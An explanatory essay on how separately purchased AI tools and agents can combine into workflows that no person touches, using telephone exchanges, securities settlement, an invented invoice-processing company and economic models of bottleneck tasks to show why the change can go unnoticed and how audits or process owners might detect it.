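# How separate AI automations add up to workflows without people, and how to detect it

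## What does it mean for a workflow to need no people?

A workflow without people is a series of steps that takes an item of business from start to finish with no person acting on it. Telephone companies have run such workflows since the early twentieth century, and banks and securities firms have for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) allows more kinds of work to run this way, because it can handle ordinary language and make judgements that previously required clerks. An organisation may also arrive at such a workflow gradually, by buying a tool for one step and, a year later, another for the next.

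Paying a supplier's invoice illustrates the basic terms. The invoice arrives by e-mail. Someone types its details into the accounts system, compares it with the order, approves it and sends the money. Each of these actions is a *step*, the smallest unit of work, and the steps in order make up the *workflow*. A single invoice going through the workflow is a *case*. Any point at which a person acts on the invoice, or checks it before it goes on, is a *human touch*. Suppose the company installs software that takes an invoice through every step as long as its figures agree with the order. If an invoice is for twelve chairs but the order was for ten, the software sends it to a clerk as an *exception*. The percentage of invoices that get through with no human touch is the *untouched share*, which industry calls the touchless or straight-through rate. At an untouched share of 90%, the company still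 employs people to deal with one invoice in ten. "Without people" therefore describes the route a case takes, and the accounts department may still have as many staff as before.

A step in a workflow can use AI and still need a person. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), which presents an economic model of how firms divide work between staff and AI, distinguishes three modes. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, a person uses AI and verifies its output. A step is automated only if AI completes it with no direct human intervention. A tool that drafts an approval for a clerk to read therefore leaves the clerk in the workflow.

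*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase et al., 2025) defines process automation more broadly, as assigning at least one task, or at least one link between two tasks, to a machine. Including links is important. If one program extracts the figures from an invoice, a clerk copies them into a second program, and that program pays the invoice, then connecting the two programs removes the clerk's step, even though neither program does anything new.

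### Taking part, being needed and having influence

A workflow can run without people in three senses. This can mean that no person acts on the case, that the work would continue if the staff were absent, or that the result would be the same whatever the staff did.

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose software pays every invoice in an office, but the treasurer moves money into the account each morning and sets the limit above which no payment goes out. Nobody takes part in paying any given invoice, but the payments soon stop if the treasurer stays at home, and her limit affects which suppliers are paid. In a second office, a clerk opens each invoice, and the software pays it unless he rejects it within two days. He takes part and his rejections count, but the office does not need him, because payments still go out when he is on holiday. In a third office, a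 clerk must press a key to release each payment, and his screen gives him no other option. He takes part in every payment, and none goes out without him, but his opinion of an invoice has no effect on whether it is paid.

This last clerk could refuse to press the key, and anyone who can stop the work has influence over it. The claim about influence therefore covers only the decisions staff might make while doing their job, not the decision to stop doing it. A strike can show whether the work needs them, but finding out whether they have influence takes other methods, such as planting known errors in their work.

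Whether a workflow needs people also depends on how long they are away. Software may pay invoices unattended for a week but fail in the second month, when a large supplier changes the layout of its bills. By then, the people who have to step in may have forgotten how. Vu and colleagues reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and report that people who rely on successful automation can lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity and can struggle to react adequately when the technology fails. Much of that research covers settings such as aircraft and nuclear power plants, often in emergencies, so whether its findings apply to office work still needs to be tested.

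### Work on a case and work around it

The treasurer in the example has a role in the workflow but never handles an invoice. Most workflows have several people who, like her, don't work on individual cases. Vu and colleagues describe a business process in which participants carry out the tasks, while a process manager monitors performance and starts a redesign if the results disappoint, and software developers build the automation that the manager commissions. Other people maintain the machines, set the goals, own the business and are legally responsible for its mistakes.

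The people who set up and oversee a workflow usually remain after people stop handling individual cases. Their influence can be large, since one changed setting alters every later case, but it differs from a clerk's. A clerk who sees an odd invoice can telephone the supplier, while a manager who watches monthly totals will probably not learn of the invoice unless it moves the totals. A workflow without people is also much smaller than the economy without people that some writers fear, in which machines would take over the work around the cases as well.

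### Telephone exchanges

The longest-running example is the telephone call. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces its history at AT&T, which dominated American telephony from the 1880s to the 1980s. In a manual exchange, an "A" operator watched for the light that signalled a waiting caller and took the request. She usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the connection. Calls to another exchange might also need a "tandem" operator. The "A" operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket, and at peak times she might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour.

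Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. In later versions, turning a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors at the exchange until the circuit was complete, without an operator. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

One of the operator's steps had moved to the caller, though. According to an economic history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the Bell companies, AT&T's local subsidiaries, believed that automatic systems put more of the work onto customers, who had to dial the numbers themselves. Anyone who counts human touches must therefore state whether the count includes customers or only staff.

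A telephone workers' strike in August 1983 gave some evidence on whether calls needed staff. About 675,000 workers walked out of a system that handled 561 million calls a day, and according to Time's *A trend-setting settlement* most communications carried on as normal. The delays were in services that staff still handled. Two days into the walkout, the Christian Science Monitor's *US phone union hopes for new strike talks soon* reported that directly dialled calls went through smoothly, while callers who wanted an operator or directory information had to wait. The evidence is limited because supervisors stood in for some of the strikers, and a strike of a few weeks is too short to show what happens when nobody repairs the switching equipment.

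The exceptions also persisted. During another strike, in 1986, an AT&T spokesman told The Harvard Crimson that about 10% of the company's 33 million daily calls required an operator. AT&T employed 36,000 union operators to handle those roughly 3.3 million calls a day.

When American telephone companies automated local calls, they employed fewer operators but more people in other jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare cities before and after their first change to dial service, focusing on those with at most 100,000 inhabitants. The number of operators fell by nearly half, and those who stayed handled calls such as long-distance, information and emergency calls. The companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

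The change from manual to automatic telephone service was largely benign for callers. Manual service in large cities was becoming slow, error-prone and hard to staff, because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion. The effect on workers was mixed. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found that later cohorts of young women were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work made up for the lost operator posts. But women who were operators at the time of the change were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work a decade later.

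### Straight-through processing

In finance, a workflow that no person touches is called *straight-through processing*. When an investment manager buys shares for several funds in one order, the manager tells the broker how to divide them (the allocation), the broker sends back the details of the trade (the confirmation), the manager or a custodian bank agrees to them (the affirmation), and money and shares change hands (settlement). In straight-through processing, machines do all of this. The *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report* from the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which covers 2025, defines it as automation of the entire process from trade execution through settlement "without manual intervention". DTCC owns the service that compares the two sides' records of a trade, and a trade for which that service finds no match becomes an exception. People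 in the industry often use the term more loosely. An executive interviewed for *Straight Through to...What?*, in the trade magazine WatersTechnology, described it as reducing human touch as far as possible while keeping people for the exceptions that call for judgement.

Here the regulator wanted to remove manual steps. In the Federal Register (2023), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declared a "strong interest in advancing the objective of straight-through processing". It also wanted trades affirmed on the day they are made, because this makes exceptions and processing errors less likely to delay settlement. The resulting rule, *Straight-through processing by clearing agencies that provide a central matching service*, requires such agencies to maintain written policies that promote straight-through processing and to file a yearly report with figures on their users' manual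 and automated processes. A clerk who retypes a trade adds delay and occasional mistakes, and it is hard to see what safeguard is lost when a machine sends the record instead.

Little manual entry remained in 2025, according to DTCC's figures. Users typed or uploaded fewer than 0.02% of allocations and fewer than 0.15% of confirmations through the matching platform's own screens. These percentages cover only the submission of records, not the share of trades completed from start to finish without human involvement. Only 53% of the eligible volume on the same platform went through the workflow that also affirms matched trades automatically. Nearly all trades in that workflow were affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date, compared with about 89% of trades on the manual route. Part of the gap may come from who uses each route, since DTCC notes that manual affirmation is concentrated among custodians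 and managers outside the United States.

People also have roles outside the trades themselves. A management council reviews the strategy for straight-through processing, a board oversees the company's obligations, and an officer certifies the annual report as true and correct. DTCC also keeps some processes manual, either because clients need them or because it judges that automating them isn't worth the cost.

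### What AI agents add

Dial exchanges and trade matching both depend on input in a fixed form. A rotary dial transmits only digits. Callers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to print letters beside the numbers on the dial before callers could reach an exchange without an operator. Similarly, payment systems send a message to a clerk if it gives a bank's name instead of its code or contains a request in plain English. For most of the twentieth century, people still handled the steps that required understanding a sentence or weighing a doubtful case.

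The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 can do many of those steps. An agent is a program that runs on a language model and carries out several actions in a row, using other software. Demirer and colleagues describe the capabilities of current AI as "broad but jagged", meaning that AI may do one step well and the next one badly. In their hypothetical example, a data scientist's work has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. AI does the middle three, and the data scientist checks only the report. They call such a run of steps an *AI chain*. This workflow still needs a person to define the question and present the findings, but nobody looks at the data or the analysis on the way to the report. The example shows that the number of human touches depends on how a firm joins the steps as well as on what AI can do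 in each of them.

Joining automated tools has also become easier. A tool that fetches data and a tool that drafts reports can both work with ordinary text, so a firm that bought them in different years, for different reasons, may be able to connect them with little redesign. AT&T, by contrast, needed new handsets, numbers and directories, and had to teach its customers to dial. Local newspapers nearly always reported the date of the change. The SEC published its rule and took comments on it. In both cases somebody decided that people should no longer handle the ordinary case, and outsiders could read about the decision. A firm can connect two office tools without announcing it. A workflow might lose its last human step without anyone having decided that it should, and it is unclear who would notice.

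## How do separate purchases add up, and why does none of them show it?

In this invented example, a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and processes them in an eight-step workflow that takes staff an average of 18 minutes per invoice. A clerk registers the invoice (1 minute), types its details into the accounts system (3), matches it to an order (4) and assigns it to an account (2). If the invoice doesn't match the order, the clerk writes to the supplier and resolves the mismatch. This takes 15 minutes and happens with one invoice in five, so it adds an average of 3 minutes per invoice. A manager then approves the invoice (2), and a colleague in treasury pays it (1) and reconciles the payment with the bank statement (2).

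Over three years the company makes five purchases. It starts with a document reader that registers invoices and extracts their data. A year later it adds a tool that matches each invoice to the right order and account. It then buys a payment service from its bank that also handles reconciliation. The fourth purchase is an AI agent that takes over correspondence with suppliers about mismatches, and the fifth is a tool that approves 90% of invoices by itself and leaves the rest to the manager.

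| Purchase | Steps it takes over | Minutes saved per invoice | Minutes left | Steps at which staff handle every invoice | Untouched share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 18 | 7 | 0% |
| Document reader | Register, extract data | 4 | 14 | 5 | 0% |
| Matching tool | Match to order, assign to account | 6 | 8 | 3 | 0% |
| Bank's payment service | Pay, reconcile | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0% |
| Supplier-query agent | Resolve mismatches | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
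| Approval tool | 90% of approvals | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 90% |

The last purchase saves the least time, but it raises the share of invoices that no person touches from 0% to 90%. The four purchases before it save 16 minutes in total but leave that share at 0%, because the manager still looks at every invoice.

Minutes and untouched share behave so differently because minutes add up across steps, while the untouched share multiplies. Let *p* be the share of invoices on which a person does a given step, and *t* the minutes the step then takes. The human time per invoice is the sum of *p* × *t* over the eight steps. The untouched share is the product of the eight values of (1 − *p*), provided that needing a person at one step doesn't change an invoice's chance of needing one at another. If a person does even one step on every invoice, that step's factor is 0, and so is the product. Before the fifth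 purchase, the factor was 1 for seven steps and 0 for approval, so the product was 0. The approval tool raised the approval factor to 0.9, and the product rose to 0.9 with it.

### The same products in another order

Suppose the company had bought the approval tool first. It would have saved the same 1.8 minutes, but the share of invoices that no person touched would have stayed at zero, since clerks still typed, matched and paid every invoice. Adding the document reader and the matching tool wouldn't have changed that. Most of the increase would have come with the bank's payment service, which only moves money and makes no judgement about any invoice. It would have raised the share to 72%, because four in five invoices have no mismatch and the approval tool passes nine in ten of those. The supplier-query agent, bought last, would have raised it to 90%.

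The share of invoices that no person handles jumps with whichever purchase removes the last step at which a person handles every case. The jump depends on the sequence of purchases, so a buyer cannot find it by studying one product. Two companies could buy the same approval tool for the same reasons, and the share would stay the same in one but rise from zero to 90% in the other. Averaged over all 120 orders in which a company could make the five purchases, each of the four tools that work on every invoice adds 21.6 percentage points, and the supplier-query agent adds 3.6. These averages are a fair way to divide the credit, but they don't describe what happens at any actual company.

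The untouched share also provides no early warning. A finance director who had tracked it from the start would have seen 0% four times in a row and might have concluded that people were as involved as ever. She would have learned more from the number of steps at which staff handle every invoice, which had fallen from seven to one before the approval tool arrived.

### What the buyers write down

For each purchase, somebody writes a risk assessment and a business case that counts the hours saved, and the company files both with the contract. At 10,000 invoices a month, the matching tool saves 1,000 hours and the approval tool saves 300, so the approval tool looks like the least important of the five purchases, even though it ends the manager's review. Companies do seem to judge AI agents this way. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that reducing headcount came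 last among the reasons for adopting agents in a 2026 survey of 750 enterprise leaders by the software company AvePoint and Osterman Research. The leaders measured the return in manual effort saved and faster processes. A buyer who wants to save effort doesn't need to ask how many cases a person still sees.

The baseline also changes between purchases. Whoever writes a business case compares the tool with the workflow at the time, which took 18 minutes per invoice before the document reader and 2 minutes before the approval tool. A board that read only the fifth business case would learn that the company could cut the time spent on an invoice from 2 minutes to 12 seconds, but not that staff had spent 18 minutes on the same work three years earlier. A moving baseline does not always hide the change, though. The approval tool's saving is the smallest of the five in hours or money, but the largest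 as a percentage of the time remaining, at 90%. A board member who saw that percentage might well ask who would be left.

Different people also sign for the purchases. The accounts department buys the document reader and the matching tool, the treasury deals with the bank, the purchasing department pays for the agent that writes to suppliers, and the finance director's office buys the approval tool. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this division as normal, with business units automating their own domains independently even though their work is connected. In its example, a personnel department's agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with IT agents that grant access to systems and finance agents that set up the payroll. If the three departments connect their agents directly, one entry could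 lead to a login and a salary without anyone stepping in, and no single department would have bought that whole workflow.

Each risk assessment can rely on a human check that a later purchase removes. In the imaginary company, the assessment for the document reader relies on a clerk to catch misread amounts when matching invoices to orders. A year later, the matching tool replaces that clerk. Its assessment, like those for the payment service and the supplier-query agent, relies on the manager, who looks at every invoice before payment. When the company considers the approval tool, the buyer can point out that two tools have already verified the figures and that the company made hardly any wrong payments last year. Both statements are true, but the manager was still checking invoices last year, and nobody counted how many errors she stopped.

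Tools in a chain may also check each other's work less well than the same number of people would. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can share a weakness, so the same input defeats all of them, and that agents can reinforce each other's errors where independent evaluation is needed. If the document reader and the approval tool run on the same language model, an invoice laid out to mislead one may also mislead the other. Testing either product on its own would not reveal this.

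### Automation that nobody bought

Some automation arrives without a business case. Companies rent much of their software over the internet, and the suppliers can add functions whenever they like. The security company Darktrace claims in *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that suppliers have added AI features to every such application, and that employees without deep technical knowledge can now build their own automations. "Every" is a vendor's exaggeration, but automation could plausibly enter a company this way. The imaginary company might not have had to buy its approval tool. An update to the accounts software could have added automatic approval, and someone in the finance department could have switched it on.

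The security company Nudge Security measured the employees' side of this using data from its customers' systems, as summarised in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). Among organisations with at least one AI agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on two or more platforms. Many agents ran inside project trackers and similar tools that teams already used every day. Jaime Blasco, Nudge Security's chief technology officer, said that such tools are turning into agent platforms "whether or not anyone decided they should be".

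According to that account, an employee often links an AI tool to the company's e-mail, files or code by clicking "allow" once, and the permission lasts until someone revokes it. The data then goes from one cloud service to another without crossing the company's own network. One click is therefore enough to automate the link between two tasks. Many agents also work under the user account of the person who built them, so the log shows the employee's name for actions that the agent took. If the manager in the example built an agent to approve invoices under her own user account, the log would still show her name beside every approval, and the untouched share calculated from it would still be 0%.

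Some organisations keep an inventory of the AI tools and agents they use, but few of these inventories are complete. In the *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026) by the security company WitnessAI, 70% of respondents said they were already using or piloting agents, and 18% of those said that all their agents were formally inventoried and approved by security. Even a complete inventory for the imaginary company, listing all five tools with their names, owners and purposes, would not show that the tools run one after another with no person involved between them.

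An inventory of links would help more, as would a record of what happened to each case along the whole route. Deloitte counts audit trails that capture the full chain of an agent's actions as a sign of mature governance, and found that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked such governance for agents. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that AI is changing from a tool at one person's desk into a component of workflows, so companies have to rethink how they manage processes. It adds that people who oversee such a workflow need a way to intervene while it is running.

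### Who approves AI tools and agents

In technology companies, 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight, and 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, according to EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026). The poll covered 500 business leaders in the American technology industry, as CIO Dive notes. Departments in this sector are probably unusually able to adopt AI on their own. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) says that almost every department in the sector has the skills to build and deploy AI without waiting for the rest of the organisation.

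In an earlier EY survey (Insurance Journal, 2025), two-thirds of companies let employees develop or deploy AI agents independently in some form. Of these, 60% had formal policies that covered the whole organisation, so roughly a quarter of all the companies surveyed let staff set up agents without such a policy. Half also said they lacked a high level of visibility into how employees used agents.

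Executives may not know how much they are missing. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found that 90% of executives felt confident about their organisation's view of its AI tools, while 52% of employees admitted to using AI tools without approval. In the AvePoint survey, the share of organisations unable to tell whether employees used unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026, and 21.1% could not account for unsanctioned agents. The rise could reflect a loss of control, but it may equally mean that more respondents have learned to doubt their own lists of AI tools. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 found unknown AI agents in 82% of enterprises, according to the headline of The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

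These numbers need some discounting. Okta, AvePoint, WitnessAI and Nudge Security sell products for controlling or finding AI tools, another such company commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance survey, and EY sells advice. "Unapproved" also covers a good deal of harmless use that removes no human step from a workflow, such as an employee rewording an e-mail with the wrong chatbot. Richard Wainwright, an adviser at Okta, told Raconteur that ChatGPT could count as unapproved at a firm that subscribes to Claude (*Unapproved AI use shows adoption is outpacing governance*).

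A larger problem is that the surveys count tools, agents, initiatives and policies, and a company can remove the last person from a workflow without changing any of these counts much. The closest measure comes from AvePoint's survey, which asked respondents to estimate how many work processes involve agents. SecurityBuzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* gives their answers as 26.6% a year before the survey, 39.1% at the time of the survey and 54.8% expected a year later. But a process "involves" an agent as soon as an agent does one step. The imaginary company's invoice process would have been counted once it had the supplier-query agent, and the approval tool would not have changed the count. The surveys make it credible that nobody has an overview in many firms, but it is still unknown how many workflows have lost their last person.

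### Kahn's tyranny of small decisions

Long before AI, economists were discussing outcomes that nobody chose. The best-known treatment is Alfred Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), whose leading example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the story. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it ran all year and in all weather. People who could go by car, bus or plane usually did, the fares no longer supported the service, and the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. Each commuter had only ever decided how to make one journey at a time, while the railway had to decide whether to keep the whole service.

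Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and their choices add up to a large market decision *X* equal to 100*x*, the same consumers would not necessarily have voted for *X*. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers make their choices. Each time travellers chose the car over the train, they made the end of the train service slightly more likely, but they assumed the train would still be there the next time it snowed.

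That assumption is the closest parallel between the argument and the invoice example. The people who bought the matching tool assumed that a manager would keep looking at every invoice, much as the travellers took the train for granted. Nobody presented the five purchases to the company as one proposal, so nobody had the chance to accept or refuse it.

Kahn's example is a poor fit in other respects. His travellers each acted for themselves, and none of them could have kept the line open alone. The invoices belong to one company, whose finance director could have requested all five files and read them in an hour. According to a Living Economics summary of Kahn's article, markets are made to offer small decisions, and only a government can put a big one to the voters. In a company, any senior manager can put the big decision on the agenda of the next meeting. If it never gets there, the reason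 is what managers know and what their employers reward them for, which a better market would not change.

Kahn's argument also requires a loss. He suggested asking each resident how much he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the total was more than the residents had been paying in fares, the closure was a market failure. Kahn thought it would have been, though his evidence was his own answer to the question. The company could similarly ask what it would pay to have a manager look at every invoice. The approval tool saves 300 hours of her time a month. If she used to stop duplicate bills and frauds worth more than those hours, the company is worse off and hasn't noticed. If she approved everything unread, it has gained the hours and lost nothing. The result of small decisions is a "tyranny" only in the first case, and the five files don't record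 the value of what she stopped.

The company is also in a worse position than the commuters. People in Ithaca heard about the railway's eventual decision because the trains stopped. When the approval tool goes live, suppliers get their money as before, or a little sooner, so they may not notice that anything has changed.

### Small steps under an overseer

*The Tyranny of Small Steps* (Haraldsson, Sverdrup and colleagues, 2005) extends Kahn's idea to systems that do have someone in charge. In its model, a protected core is surrounded by a tolerance zone, where an overseer halts any encroachment larger than a detection limit but misses smaller ones. At each review, the overseer replaces the lost part of the zone with part of the core. The zone keeps its size, so over time the core loses exactly as much as the encroachers gain.

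Swedish town planning provides an example. Residents around a protected open space extend their properties a little way into it. The local authority would stop a large development at once, but it notices the small extensions only when it revises its master plan, typically every four years. It can then reclaim the land or redraw the boundary. If the residents resist strongly enough, it redraws the boundary, and the next extensions start from the new one.

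In the company, the detection limit might be a rule that any project saving more than 1,500 hours a month must go to the board. The largest of the five purchases saves 1,000 hours, so the board sees none of them, although together they save almost 3,000. The review might be the yearly update of the procedures manual. Its editor describes the tools now in use, and the company judges the next purchase against that new description.

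Haraldsson and colleagues propose more transparency, which lowers the detection limit. This would work badly for the invoices if the company applied it to hours. With a limit of 500 hours, the board would see the document reader and the matching tool, neither of which ended the manager's review, but would still miss the approval tool, at 300 hours. The board would have to track a different quantity, such as the number of steps at which staff handle every case. The model also treats losses as permanent unless someone halts the process completely, whereas the company could restore the manager's review the next morning if she still remembered how to do it.

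*The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) describes a similar drift in customer service. A company introduces a chatbot that drafts replies for its staff, later lets it answer whole categories of questions alone, and may eventually close an entire tier of the service. The company can justify each step on grounds of efficiency. The paper argues that firms drift towards less human contribution, even when they set out to strengthen it, because they make decisions based on immediate measures such as response time and cost per conversation. The chatbot example illustrates this mechanism but doesn't show how often companies go as far as closing a tier.

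Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect competition to push firms and governments to replace people bit by bit, and they expect those that hold back to lose out to those that don't. Kahn's original condition holds again at that scale, since no one has authority over all the participants. Someone does have that authority inside a single firm, so evidence about one company's invoices is little help in judging their larger claim.

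### When somebody does see the whole

Many companies do not automate piece by piece. A company that redesigns its whole invoice workflow can list all eight steps on one page and decide where to keep people. It could also buy all five functions from one supplier under one contract. The supplier would probably put the share of invoices that no person handles on the first page of its offer, because accounts departments know this figure and want it high. Invoice processing is therefore among the workflows least likely to lose their last person without anyone noticing. Much other office work has no measure this familiar.

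*A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) recommends this kind of deliberate redesign, around the whole workflow and with an explicit place for human oversight, because it finds that companies often use AI as isolated tools within their existing workflows. In such companies, people still connect the steps, and many companies may not have got much further. Grant Thornton found that 9% of companies across all industries described agentic AI as fully integrated into their workflows, compared with 24% in technology. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 leaders, 25% said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. A company that has made only two of five purchases still has time to examine the whole sequence.

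Even without a redesign, a company may have a process owner, a manager who is responsible for a workflow from start to finish, whichever department does the work. She would notice the accumulation if she had to approve every change, including software updates, new links between tools, and agents that employees build for themselves. She would also need the authority to refuse a tool that another department wants to pay for. Reid and colleagues assume similar control when they limit their analysis to organisations that control how all their agents are configured and deployed. But according to WitnessAI's figures, fewer than one in five organisations that use or pilot agents have a complete, approved list of them. If the owner's responsibility doesn't extend beyond the accounts department, she will see the document reader and the matching tool but not the bank's service.

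Internal auditors can also detect a workflow without people by following a sample of invoices from arrival to payment. They do not need to know which tools were bought or who bought them, but the records must distinguish a manager from an agent that uses her account. The result depends on when they check. Auditors who followed ten invoices after the fifth purchase would find about nine that no person had touched. A month earlier, they would have found the manager's approval on all ten and probably no reason to report anything.

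## Do the tasks that AI does badly keep people in the workflow?

In the invoice example, the company could buy a tool for every step. Suppose instead that no tool on the market could approve invoices reliably. The manager would keep looking at every invoice, however good the other four tools became. Approval would be a *bottleneck task*, a task that AI does badly and that limits the quality or quantity of the whole output. If most workflows contain such a task, separate automations will save a lot of time but still leave a person in most workflows. Economists have made a good case for this. Related models imply, however, that people may stay only until AI can do the remaining tasks, and that automating those tasks will matter more than all the automation before it.

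### Why the last task is the hardest to automate

The argument that automation will stall starts from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. In this model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one worthless step makes the whole product worthless. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor, who applied the idea to computers in 2015. He wrote that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

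*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one of her tasks, she spreads the freed time over her other tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives the example of a lawyer who can take more care over strategy because she no longer has to review documents.

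Suppose a worker has ten hours for ten tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the output is the ten qualities multiplied together. If she spends one hour on each task, the output is 1. If a machine takes over one task, she has 10/9 of an hour for each of the other nine, and their combined quality rises to (10/9)^9, or about 2.58. The output is now 2.58 times the machine's quality, so the machine improves the result if its quality is above about 0.39, well below the 1 she achieved on the same task.

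When the worker still does *n* tasks, the break-even quality for the next machine is (10/*n*)^*n* divided by (10/(*n* − 1))^(*n* − 1), and for the last task it is 10.

| Task to automate next | Her hours on each task she still does | Break-even machine quality | Break-even as a share of her own quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 3rd | 1.25 | 0.49 | 39% |
| 5th | 1.67 | 0.67 | 40% |
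| 7th | 2.50 | 1.05 | 42% |
| 9th | 5.00 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 10th | 10.00 | 10.00 | 100% |

For each of the first nine tasks, a machine half as good as the worker is good enough to take over, because she can spend the freed time doing her remaining tasks better. At the tenth, she has no other task to improve, so the machine must match a person who spends all ten hours on it. A machine with a quality of 3 at every task would take over nine of them, but would have to become more than three times as good to take over the tenth.

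The size of this gap depends on how quality increases with hours worked. If quality rose only with the square root of the hours, the break-even point would be 0.62 for the first task and 3.16 for the last. The last task would still be the hardest, but by a smaller margin.

### Several machines at once, and higher pay

In the example so far, machines cost nothing, and the firm adopts them one at a time as they improve. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may instead have to adopt several together, even if machine quality improves smoothly. This happens in the example if a unit of output is worth $1 and each machine costs $5. At a machine quality of 0.95, no number of machines pays for itself. At 0.96, the firm does best with five, although any one of them alone would lose money. Demirer and colleagues also find that firms adopt AI for several steps at once, but in their model this happens because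 a person has to check only the last output of a run of neighbouring AI steps.

This differs from the invoice company, where every purchase paid for itself. A firm that judged each of the five machines separately would reject the first and never consider the others. Someone would have to propose all five together, which would require looking at the whole job. Where bottlenecks lead firms to adopt several automations at once, a large change is less likely to go unnoticed.

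Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers can earn more under partial automation, because the machines raise the value of the bottleneck tasks that people keep. They conclude that forecasts that add up the tasks exposed to AI will overstate job losses where tasks depend on each other. Gans connects this to a May 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans thinks this can happen, but only if lower prices and better service attract enough new customers. He adds that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible prospect, because the firm then has an alternative to the worker.

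### What happens to the freed hours

The bar in the table rises only if the worker's hours stay fixed. If the firm shortens her day by one hour for each task it automates, every remaining task still gets one hour, and her work never improves. A machine then has to match a quality of only 1 at the last task, the same as at the first, and the firm can accept even lower quality because it saves on wages.

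The right assumption depends on the work. A lawyer or a radiologist can usually put another hour into a hard case. The invoice manager needed two minutes per invoice both before the company bought any tools and after it had bought four. The company took the 16 saved minutes out of the workflow, as it had planned in its business cases. In general, a buyer who justifies a tool by the hours it saves is planning to remove those hours, which leaves little time for the focus mechanism.

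Gans similarly expects judgement to remain a bottleneck in professional services, medicine and management, and AI to displace people more directly in clerical work, though much depends on whether AI removes the expert tasks or the routine ones. The O-ring argument is therefore weakest for high-volume work such as processing invoices and claims, where workflows without people are already most common.

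### Why early automation may save little

Automating a task sometimes saves hardly any time. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* quotes an example from the economist Philip Trammell, in which a programmer spends half her time writing code and half debugging it. Say each takes four hours a day, and an AI tool takes over the writing. She now has to debug code she doesn't know. If this slows her to 80% of her usual speed, debugging takes five hours and the tool saves three hours instead of four. If it slows her to half speed, debugging takes all eight hours, so the tool saves no time and she may as well write the code herself.

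Now suppose a second tool takes over the debugging. Nobody has to understand the code any more, and all eight hours are saved. The second tool seems to save the whole day and the first seems useless, although both are needed.

Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) describes this as a general property of work in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones. Automating the first few of these related tasks has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks raises output by more. The gain is larger still if machines also learn by doing and cover a wider range of tasks than any one person can. As evidence, Trammell cites a paper by Shen and Tamkin, which he says found "basically just that". Marginal Revolution takes his argument as a reason to expect AI to speed up economic growth much later than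 the models' power would suggest, and then perhaps all at once.

At the invoice company, the hours fell with every purchase and only the untouched share jumped. In Trammell's model, the hours can also change suddenly. The model predicts small savings when half of a workflow is automated, so a firm at that stage might wrongly conclude from its savings that AI has reached its limit there. But the model only shows how large the effect would be if machines learned to do the remaining tasks, and gives no reason to think that they will.

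### Bottlenecks in the whole economy

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor 2026), a set of lecture slides, summarises work by Jones and Tonetti in which the tasks people still do are weak links. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of all costs, output would grow by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at one half, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%.

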